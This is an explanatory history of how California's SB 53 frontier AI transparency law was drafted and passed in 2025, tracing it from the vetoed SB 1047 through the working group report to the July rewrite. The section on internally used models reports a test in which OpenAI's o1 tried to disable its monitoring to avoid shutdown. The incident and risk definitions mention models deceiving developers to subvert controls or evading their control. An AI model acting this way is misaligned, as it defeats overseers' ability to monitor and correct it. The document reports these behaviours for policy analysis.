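# How California's SB 53 was drafted and passed in 2025

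## What is SB 53, and what came before it?

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the AI models that take the most computing power to train and the companies that build them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, making it Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025. The signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. All developers of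 these models, whatever their size, must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risk, and it creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the state provides funding. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaches of the publication and reporting duties, but only from the largest developers. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes these measures as "commonsense guardrails".

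SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition includes the models behind ChatGPT and Claude but excludes a program that only recommends films. The number of operations, known as training compute, includes those used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training after the original run.

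The figure of 10^26 is a total number of operations, not a speed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, mistakenly gives the same threshold in an earlier bill as operations "per second". That earlier bill defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum, so the actual time would be longer.

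A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, a threshold added to the bill late.

### SB 1047

Wiener had already got one frontier AI bill through the Legislature. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day. It applied to models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but only if that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning one of these, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. All of these were "covered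 models" under the bill.

SB 53 mostly governs what developers disclose. SB 1047 would also have governed what they could build and release. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which roughly meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision; and other harms of comparable severity.

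Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. The developer would also have needed a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify how the developer would test for critical harm and under what conditions it would shut the model down, in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer had complied. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full one.

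Before releasing the model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the procedure, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for much beyond training and evaluation. SB 53 has no equivalent prohibition.

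The bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, inside the state's Government Operations Agency, would have approved regulations updating the compute thresholds. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

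SB 1047 based its main penalty on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages. The bill's whistleblower protections and plan for CalCompute drew less attention, but both were carried into SB 53.

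### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using a model's size to decide whether the bill covered it. He wrote that the bill ignored whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This description is fair as far as it goes, since the bill's duties applied to a model however its customers used it. But a test based on the context of use, while it would work reasonably well for a model that screens loan applications, would do little about a general-purpose chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen, because nobody has deployed that chatbot in a high-risk setting.

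He also warned that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller and more specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The text of SB 1047 gives this objection some support. State regulators could have moved the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million cost floor sat in the statute itself. A cheap model would have stayed outside the main duties however capable it became. (The whistleblower section was an exception and reached models of any size.)

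Finally, Newsom would not accept a law that was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He did not define the phrase, though it presumably means a study of where the technology is heading and how fast. Wiener took the objection as an insult to the scientific work behind the bill. In a statement from his California Senate District 11 office, he replied that leading AI researchers had helped to craft SB 1047, and he complained that the governor faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough. These two criticisms are less contradictory than he suggested, because someone who thinks size is a poor proxy for danger can consistently say that a size threshold catches harmless uses and misses dangerous models.

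In the message, Newsom also conceded that California should not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. None of this committed him to signing a later bill, but Wiener could tell from it roughly what one would need.

### The working group

Newsom announced an alternative when he vetoed SB 1047. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he said he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers and industry leaders on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. He had faulted SB 1047 for lacking this kind of analysis.

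The result was the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft report in March 2025. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared on 17 June and dealt mainly with transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and the choice of thresholds.

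On 7 January 2025, before either document came out, Wiener introduced a new bill with one sentence of operative text. In that form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) declared an intent to pass safeguards for frontier models and to build the state's capacity to use AI, in legislation that "may include, but is not limited to" the working group's findings. This kind of placeholder, known in Sacramento as a spot bill, gave Wiener a bill number and a place in the calendar, and it tied the bill to the work of the governor's experts.

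### How a bill moves through Sacramento

A California bill must pass the 40-member Senate and the 80-member Assembly in identical form before it goes to the governor. In each house, one or more policy committees first examine its substance. SB 53 went through Governmental Organization and Judiciary in the Senate, and through Judiciary and then Privacy and Consumer Protection, which handles most technology bills, in the Assembly. A bill's author can rewrite it in committee before any vote, using changes recorded as author's amendments. The committee can also require its own changes as a condition of approving the bill.

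Bills that cost the state money go next to an appropriations committee, which places the expensive ones on its suspense file. The committee holds them there until a single hearing, when it releases some, often with amendments, and blocks the rest. *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress by the bill tracker LegiScan, shows that SB 53 went through this twice, from 21 April to 23 May in the Senate and from 20 to 29 August in the Assembly. Bills that clear appropriations go to a vote of the full house, and then the second house repeats the whole sequence.

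If the second house has changed the bill, it returns to the first for concurrence, a vote to accept the changes. Concurrence mattered more for SB 53 than for many bills, where it is a formality, because the text the Senate first passed, 37 to 0 on 28 May, had none of the publication duties that now define the law. Senators voted on those duties only at concurrence, in September. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and the Legislature needs two thirds of each house to override a veto. SB 53 reached Newsom on 23 September, and he signed it six days later.

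### The eight versions

LegiScan lists eight versions of the bill before it was signed. Wiener replaced the January sentence on 27 February. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, is titled *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) and covers only those two subjects. Both came from SB 1047, and Newsom had criticised neither in his veto message. The larger change came on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) reported that the main additions would require developers above a compute threshold to publish safety protocols and report incidents. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener brought the working group's findings into the bill through these amendments.

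| Version (2025) | Origin | Main change or content |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Introduction | One sentence of legislative intent |
| 27 February | Author's amendments | CalCompute and whistleblower protection replace the statement of intent |
| 27 March | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | Committee amendments to the CalCompute and whistleblower bill |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | Amendments on release from the suspense file |
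| 8 July | Author's amendments | Published safety protocols and incident reporting |
| 17 July | Assembly privacy committee | Committee amendments; the text includes independent audits from 2030 |
| 2 September | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Amendments on release from the suspense file; still one class of "large developer" |
| 5 September | Assembly floor | Two tiers of developer, divided at $500 million in revenue; the text that became law |

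The 8 July text of SB 53 already included the safety protocols, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its July hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), still listed the bill's subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". By September the subject line read "Artificial intelligence models: large developers".

The last amendments to SB 53 came after the committees had finished with the bill. They sent it back to committee under Assembly Rule 77.2, which applies when the Assembly has substantially amended a bill on the floor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, cited the rule when she opened a second hearing on 11 September, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). She allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes apiece.

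## What did the bill contain before July 2025?

According to KQED's *California Lawmaker Ready to Revive the Fight Over Regulating AI*, Wiener planned to follow his one-sentence January bill with a detailed one in about a month, but he took seven weeks. The 27 February version protected people at the largest AI developers who warned of extreme risks, and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute. It carried over none of SB 1047's safety duties.

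### The whistleblower protections

The bill covered any "developer" that had trained at least one foundation model with computing power worth $100 million or more at market cloud prices. The definition did not yet depend on the number of training operations or the company's revenue. Once a company had trained one such model, its employees could report dangers from any of its foundation models, including those that cost less to train.

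The bill protected a developer's employees if they had reasonable cause to believe that its activities posed a "critical risk" or that it had made false or misleading statements about how it managed critical risk. They could disclose this information to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer could not adopt or enforce a rule or policy that stopped them from doing so, or retaliate against them if they did.

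Critical risk meant a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing or deploying a foundation model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to come about in one of four ways:

- someone creates and releases a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack;
- the model, with limited human intervention, does something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it (or solicits or abets such a crime);
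- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill defined "employee" broadly to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing risk. The September amendments dropped the contractors. Some of the wording came directly from SB 1047. The California Legislature's 27 March text, which left the whistleblower part as it stood in February, still described the contractors and advisers as handling "critical harm" from "covered models". SB 1047 had defined both terms but SB 53 did not, so a court would have had to work out what they meant. More oddly, the definition of a contractor included managers whom the Labor Commissioner found personally responsible for wilful violations of the chapter, which reads like a rule for assigning blame rather than for choosing whom to protect.

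The bill also required each developer to run an internal channel for anonymous reports of critical risk. An employee needed only a good-faith belief that such a risk existed to use it. The developer had to update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the report accused. Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, the advocacy groups that proposed the bill and worked for its passage as its sponsors, argued that the channel would cost the industry little because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes of some kind.

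An employee who suffered retaliation could sue. She had to show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The developer then had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A court could issue a temporary order while the case ran, and had to consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. The developer could not suspend such an order by appealing. An employee who won could recover her attorney's fees, but the bill set no fine for retaliation.

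### The gap in existing law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already barred employers from silencing or punishing employees who report to the authorities, but only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the information disclosed a violation of law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 8 April, gives the sponsors' argument that this was too narrow for AI. They wrote that a serious safety hazard in an older industry probably breaks some existing rule, so the law protects the person who reports it. AI developers, they argued, worked under so few rules that dangerous conduct could be legal.

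Suppose a company has spent $150 million on computing power to train a model. An engineer on its testing team finds that the model can guide someone with no scientific training through making and releasing a deadly pathogen. Her managers read the results and decide to release the model the following week anyway. She calls the Attorney General, and the company fires her.

Under section 1102.5, her case depends on whether she could reasonably think the company was breaking the law. The danger alone would probably not be enough, and she would struggle to name a law the company was breaking. SB 1047 might have forbidden the release, but it never became law. Her case would be stronger if the company had assured its customers that the model could not do this, since such a lie might violate consumer protection law.

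The February version of SB 53 would have protected an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that releasing a model could contribute to more than 100 deaths through a biological weapon, and who called an authority listed in the bill to report it. If she showed that her call contributed to her dismissal, the company would have had to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

SB 53 also allowed employees to report critical risks through the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Attorney General already ran the hotline under section 1102.7 for reports of broken laws and breaches of fiduciary duty, and had to keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review.

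The bill would not protect the engineer if she gave her results to a newspaper, even if the Attorney General had ignored her. *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, a commentary by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit project that supports insiders at AI companies, listed this among the draft's main faults. The project wanted to protect people who go public when the hotline fails or the danger is urgent. It also gave the example of a model that could do well over $1 billion in damage by mismanaging an electricity grid, without a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or any loss of control.

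The AI Whistleblower Initiative also doubted that the Attorney General's office had the expertise to judge such reports, and it objected that a company could keep secret everything it learned through the internal channel. It called the $100 million threshold for whistleblower protection arbitrary, because a cheap, specialised biology model might be more dangerous than an expensive chatbot. This objection has some force, but the threshold makes more sense than the Initiative allowed if the aim was to pass a bill without a fight over start-ups. The Initiative suspected that this was the aim, and it supported the bill even without its proposed changes.

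### CalCompute

The idea of a public computing cluster, CalCompute, dates from the introduction of SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener's office described it as a way for start-ups, researchers and community groups to take part in developing large AI systems, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. During the debate on that bill, Wiener promised the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that he would place CalCompute within the state's university system. He also promised to refine the whistleblower protections. Both parts of SB 53 therefore came from text he had already negotiated over.

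The case for the cluster was that universities could no longer afford to study the most advanced models. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a March 2024 *Washington Post* article, which reported that Meta aimed to buy 350,000 of the specialised chips needed to train AI, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. The article also cited a Stanford report that industry had produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and academics three. It quoted Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led the working group, on the public sector's decline.

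SB 53 required only a plan for CalCompute, to be written by a new 14-member consortium inside the Government Operations Agency by 1 January 2027. The agency's secretary would choose eight members, and the leaders of the Senate and the Assembly three each, from universities, national laboratories, labour organisations, public interest groups, state departments and technical experts. The plan had to estimate the cluster's cost, suggest who should fund and run it, and propose how to decide which projects could use it. The consortium had to try to place the cluster within the University of California, which could accept private donations for it. The planning would start only if the Legislature set aside money for it. By September, the agency expected the work to cost $2.5 million but could not break the figure down, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

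### Why Wiener kept these two parts

In the January interview with KQED, Wiener said that after the veto he had talked to both supporters and critics of SB 1047 to find out whether he could build more support. He did not expect the working group's recommendations until the summer, and said, "We can't wait until the summer to introduce a bill." He said he might add some or all of the recommendations once they came out. The final report came out almost three weeks after the Senate had passed SB 53, so if Wiener had waited for it, he would have had no bill advancing that year.

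In his statement for the April hearing, he argued instead for the two parts themselves. He wrote that innovation happens when talented people have "the resources they need and the freedom to speak their minds". The resources correspond to CalCompute, and the freedom to speak corresponds to the whistleblower protections. He added that the new federal administration was tearing down protections against the risks of advanced AI, and that this made California's leadership more important.

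Wiener did not say in either place why he had left out the safety duties of SB 1047. He was most likely waiting for the working group's findings, which the January text already named as a possible source. He could have started adding duties when the group's draft report came out in March, but he did not, perhaps because he wanted the final version first, or because an uncontroversial bill was easier to get through the Senate. The AI Whistleblower Initiative inferred from the first draft that the bill aimed to minimise objections and maximise its chances of passing. Wiener could have had both motives, and the votes that spring are consistent with both.

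### Amendments, votes and early opposition

The Senate Governmental Organization Committee approved the bill 13–0 on 25 March. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) called it "a slimmed down version" of the previous year's bill. The committee's amendments, added to the text two days later, changed only the CalCompute provisions. The state would reimburse consortium members' expenses but not pay them, and the consortium would dissolve after delivering its report. On 8 April the Judiciary Committee, which included Wiener, also approved the bill 13–0 and recommended it for the consent calendar, the list of measures that a house expects to pass without debate.

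The May amendments mattered more to whistleblowers. They came with a 6–0 vote in the Senate Appropriations Committee on 23 May, and the successive official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show three main changes:

| Subject | February and March | 23 May |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer could not use to silence employees | Rules, regulations and policies | Contracts as well |
| Whom an employee could tell inside the company | A colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem | Also anyone with authority over the employee |
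| What the anonymous channel covered | Critical risks | Also false or misleading statements about managing them |

The first change closed a gap in the bill, which until then had mentioned only rules, regulations and policies. In their letter to the Judiciary Committee, the sponsors had complained above all about non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which are contracts. A company might have argued that an agreement with one engineer was not a rule, regulation or policy. The second change helped an employee who took a concern to her own manager, because the manager might have no authority to investigate it.

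The Senate passed this version 37–0 on 28 May. Brian Jones, the Republican leader, voted for it, and the three senators who did not vote were all Democrats. *California Senate advances bill protecting AI whistleblowers* (Miller, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex, described the bill's predecessor, SB 1047, as the previous year's most controversial AI safety bill.

The bill initially had little recorded opposition. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16 supporters, including the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the bill's sponsors. Under opposition, its staff wrote "None received". The list covers only formal positions submitted in time for one hearing, so companies may have complained privately. The San Francisco Public Press later obtained an archive of letters to legislative committees and reported in *California's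 New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that opponents had objected strongly to whistleblower protections in early drafts. It is unclear whether any of those letters predate the July rewrite. By 16 July, eight days after the rewrite, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was recording objections from several trade associations.

In the Assembly, the bill was due to go to the privacy committee and then to Judiciary. LegiScan's history shows that the Assembly reversed the order on 12 June, without giving a reason. Assembly Judiciary therefore took up the bill first, on 1 July, and approved it 12–0. The working group had released its final report two weeks earlier, but Wiener had not yet added anything from it to the bill.

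## How did Wiener turn the working group's recommendations into bill text?

Wiener rewrote SB 53 a week after the Assembly Judiciary Committee's vote, and took much of the new material from the working group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report presented eight principles for state officials as a package and argued neither for nor against any particular law. The Office of the Governor of California (2025), which released the report on 17 June, likewise called it a framework to help policymakers in California and elsewhere. Turning the principles into a bill still required deciding who would owe what to whom, and by when.

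### What the working group recommended

Newsom had asked for a study of where AI was heading, and the working group replied, in effect, that nobody knew for certain. It followed the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in separating risks by the strength of the evidence. There was already clear evidence that AI models contributed to scams, biased decisions and violations of privacy, while the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control was "unclear but growing". Some of that evidence had emerged since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

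The working group recommended rules that would produce better evidence, and it used examples from older industries to explain why. Tobacco companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. Energy companies had modelled global warming accurately and then played it down. The group added that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. It concluded that the companies with the most information about a danger should have to disclose it, and that outsiders needed to check their claims because a company can still mislead people about what it has disclosed. The group called this approach "trust but verify".

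The working group asked for more public information in five areas: how developers obtain training data, how they assess and reduce risk, how they secure their models, how they test them before release, and what effect the models have once people use them. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they disclose. They averaged 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for measures to reduce those risks, and 15 percent for the effects of their models on the world.

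The group's most specific proposal on third-party evaluation was a safe harbour to protect independent researchers who test models in the public interest. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw may lose access to the model or face a lawsuit. The group distinguished these researchers from contractors, who may be less independent because the developer hires them. It also spoke well of third-party auditing in general, although commenters on its March draft had warned that there were few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards.

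Like the bill's sponsors, the group pointed out that many whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking. An AI company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so the group suggested that legislators consider protecting reports about a wider range of risks. It discussed, but did not settle, whether to extend protection to contractors, which would improve accountability but cost companies more.

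The working group also wanted a government system for reporting adverse events, like those for aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. Developers would have to report, and users could choose to. The group recommended that the state start with a short list of reportable harms, because a broad one might overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and revise the list as it learned more. The agency that received the reports should share them with other agencies that had relevant expertise. Several commenters complained that the draft did not define "adverse event" precisely, one of the gaps a bill would have to fill.

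The working group advised legislators to choose a threshold measure that suited the law's purpose. It considered measures based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities and the model's effect on the public, and compared them by when a company could know the result, how easily the company could measure it and whether outsiders could check it. Training compute did fairly well on these practical tests because developers can estimate it in advance. But it is a poor guide to how people will use a model, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. The group therefore advised against using compute alone and suggested it as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserved a closer look. It also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size. Whichever measure legislators chose, the group advised them to let officials change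 both the threshold number and the type of measure.

### The text of 8 July

Wiener announced the amendments on 9 July, the day after they entered the bill. He called the new language a "working draft" and invited comments, according to MultiState. The amendments gave the bill its present name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and created a single class of regulated company, the "large developer". A large developer was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The bill set no minimum for revenue or for spending on computing power.

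The term "critical risk" became "catastrophic risk". The thresholds for casualties and damage stayed the same, but the harm now had to involve a "dangerous capability" of the model. The four dangerous capabilities followed the February list of ways harm could occur, with two main changes. For weapons, the model had to be able to give expert-level help with creating or releasing one. The only crimes that now counted were extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies.

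The term "expert-level" may reflect the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as a search engine. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made this connection in their July analysis. They wrote that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide that person through making one.

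#### The safety and security protocol

Each large developer had to write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol. The name came from SB 1047, and the contents also resembled the safety frameworks that several AI companies had already published voluntarily. The developer had to describe "in specific detail":

- which of its foundation models, if any, it left out of the protocol because they posed no material catastrophic risk;
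- how it tested the others for catastrophic risk from malfunction, misuse or loss of control;
- what it did to reduce the risk, and how it judged whether this worked;
- how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments;
- whether and how it used third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- how it protected unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft or tampering by insiders as well as outsiders;
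- how it would monitor and respond to critical safety incidents, including whom it would notify and when;
- how it tested for risks from using its own models internally;
- how it decided that it had changed a model enough to need new assessments and a new transparency report.

A developer that materially changed its protocol had to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. A company could therefore relax its protocol, release a model under the weaker version, and publish the change a few weeks later. The transparency report released with the model might have revealed the change, but only to a careful reader.

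#### The transparency report

Before or when it released a new or substantially modified foundation model, a large developer had to publish a transparency report. The report had to include the results of the developer's risk assessments under its protocol, the steps it had taken in response, and any assessment of whether those steps worked. If the developer had hired a third party to assess the model, it had to publish those results too. It also had to disclose how much access the third party had and for how long, whether the third party was independent, and what restrictions the developer had placed on the third party's work or on what it could tell the public and officials.

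The working group had asked for almost exactly this information about outside testing. It worried that the public would take an outside test as an assurance of safety even if the testers had only brief access or could not speak freely.

If releasing the model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer also had to explain why it had decided to release it, how it had made that decision and the limits of its assessments. This clause might have been the hardest to defend in court. The working group had noted that the First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech, and that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A test result probably fits that description, but a company's reasons for accepting a catastrophic risk fit it less easily.

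#### Models used inside the company

The most capable AI model may be one that only its developer's employees can use. The July text therefore required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model would get around the company's oversight. Each developer would state its own schedule for doing so, in days, in its protocol.

The working group had called for oversight of internal testing as well as of released products. One of its examples was a test of OpenAI's o1 model. When testers led the model to believe that its actions were monitored and that it would be shut down for acting on its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases.

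#### False statements and redactions

The bill barred large developers from saying anything materially untrue or misleading about whether their models posed a catastrophic risk, or about how they managed that risk. The ban extended beyond the documents the bill required, so it could also have covered an interview or a speech.

Developers could redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They had to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allowed, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General a right to ask for the full protocol, but the new text left out that right.

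#### Incident reports

The Attorney General had to set up a way for large developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Developers had to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, while members of the public could choose whether to report. The Attorney General had to review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports was optional.

The bill defined four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration; harm from a catastrophic risk that had come about; loss of control of a model, resulting in death, injury or damage to property; and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The fourth excluded deception in a test designed to provoke it, so OpenAI would not have had to report the o1 result.

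A report had to include only the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short description, whether the event was the theft of a model or a mass poisoning.

#### Whistleblowers

The whistleblower protections now covered employees of "large developers" under the new definition, which replaced the old test of $100 million in computing costs. Employees could report violations of the bill's transparency duties as well as catastrophic risks. Developers could not use contracts or policies to stop outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees, from reporting such violations or risks to the authorities or the developer. Developers also had to tell staff about their rights, with a workplace notice or in writing once a year.

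The duty to "implement" the protocol may have helped employees more than any of these changes. If a company promised in its protocol to test whether each model could help with biological weapons and then skipped the test, it would now be violating state law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protected people who reported violations of law, so it would presumably have covered an employee who reported the skipped test. The working group had described this same problem, in which a company ignores its own safety policy without breaking any law.

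#### Penalties and later changes

Employees could still sue over retaliation, but only the Attorney General could seek civil penalties for breaches of the new publication and reporting duties. The bill left blanks for the ordinary maximum penalty and for the maximum if the developer had acted wilfully or recklessly. Leaving such blanks lets a committee consider a bill's duties before anyone has agreed on the fines.

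The Attorney General could also redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. In doing so, he had to consider how early a company could determine whether the law covered it, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the result. The working group had listed the same three practical considerations, in the same order, in its discussion of thresholds. He also had to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

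The attorney general could not extend the definition of "large developer" to less well-resourced developers or to those well behind the frontier. If he decided they might create a substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. MultiState nonetheless thought the rulemaking power would give him a great deal of control over AI developers.

### From safety standards to disclosure

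The July version of SB 53 did not bring back SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It required a large developer to explain how it managed catastrophic risk, but did not specify how much testing was enough or what level of risk was unacceptable. Several clauses required the developer to state only the extent to which it did something, so it could lawfully answer that it did not do it at all.

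Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can give a novice expert-level help with making a pathogen, and its safeguards are easy to get around. SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable. The July text of SB 53 would have required the company to publish the results, describe what it had done about them and give its reasons for going ahead. The release would have been legal unless the company had promised in its own protocol not to release such a model, in which case the Attorney General could have sued.

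At the hearing on 16 July, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly privacy committee, explained that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). They would then publish the protocols and have to follow them.

This approach suits a technology that changes quickly. Legislators did not have to write a safety test in 2025 that might be useless by 2027, and companies could improve their methods without the state's permission. The approach also avoided the strict standards for basic functions that Newsom had objected to in his veto message.

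But a company that could be sued for breaking its promises has a reason to promise little. The bill required detail, which would have made an empty protocol hard to defend, but a detailed description of weak testing would have met the requirement. The working group hoped that companies might compete to have better safety practices if customers, researchers and journalists could compare them. But it described this "race to the top" as the result of both disclosure by companies and verification by outsiders, and the July text provided mainly for disclosure. An employee could expose a false claim, and the Attorney General could sue over it, but the text gave nobody the job of looking for false claims.

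The findings in SB 53, introductory statements that explain the law's purpose without binding anyone, show how far Wiener had moved from SB 1047. According to one finding, collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Wiener had made due care an enforceable duty in SB 1047, but in SB 53 he only expressed the hope that developers would take it.

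Wiener also drew attention to the change, ending one of his messages announcing the amendments with the words "No liability", according to MultiState. The American Bazaar explained that a company could face civil fines for violating the bill, but that the bill added no new rules about who is responsible when AI causes harm. Victims of a disaster would have had to rely on existing law.

### How closely the bill matched the report

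The table compares the working group's main recommendations with the 8 July text. "Adapted" means Wiener took up the idea but narrowed it or changed how it would work.

| Working group's recommendation | Clause in the 8 July text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how developers assess and reduce risk | Safety and security protocol; transparency report | Adopted |
| Publish how developers secure their models | Cybersecurity section of the protocol | Adopted |
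| Publish pre-release testing, with outside testers' access and independence | Transparency report | Adopted |
| Publish how developers obtain training data | None | Left out |
| Publish how models affect the economy and the public | None | Left out |
| Oversee the internal testing and use of models | Developers publish internal-use assessments on their own schedule | Adapted |
| Have independent third parties verify developers' claims | Developers disclose any third-party assessment, but need not obtain one | Left out |
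| Protect independent researchers who test models | None | Left out |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | 15-day duty for developers; voluntary reports from the public | Adopted |
| Start with a narrow list of reportable events and revise it | Four kinds of incident, with no power to revise the list | Adapted |
| Share incident reports with other expert agencies | None | Left out |
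| Protect whistleblowers who report more than violations of law | Protection for reports of catastrophic risk | Adopted |
| Avoid using training compute as the only threshold | 10^26 operations as the only threshold | Left out |
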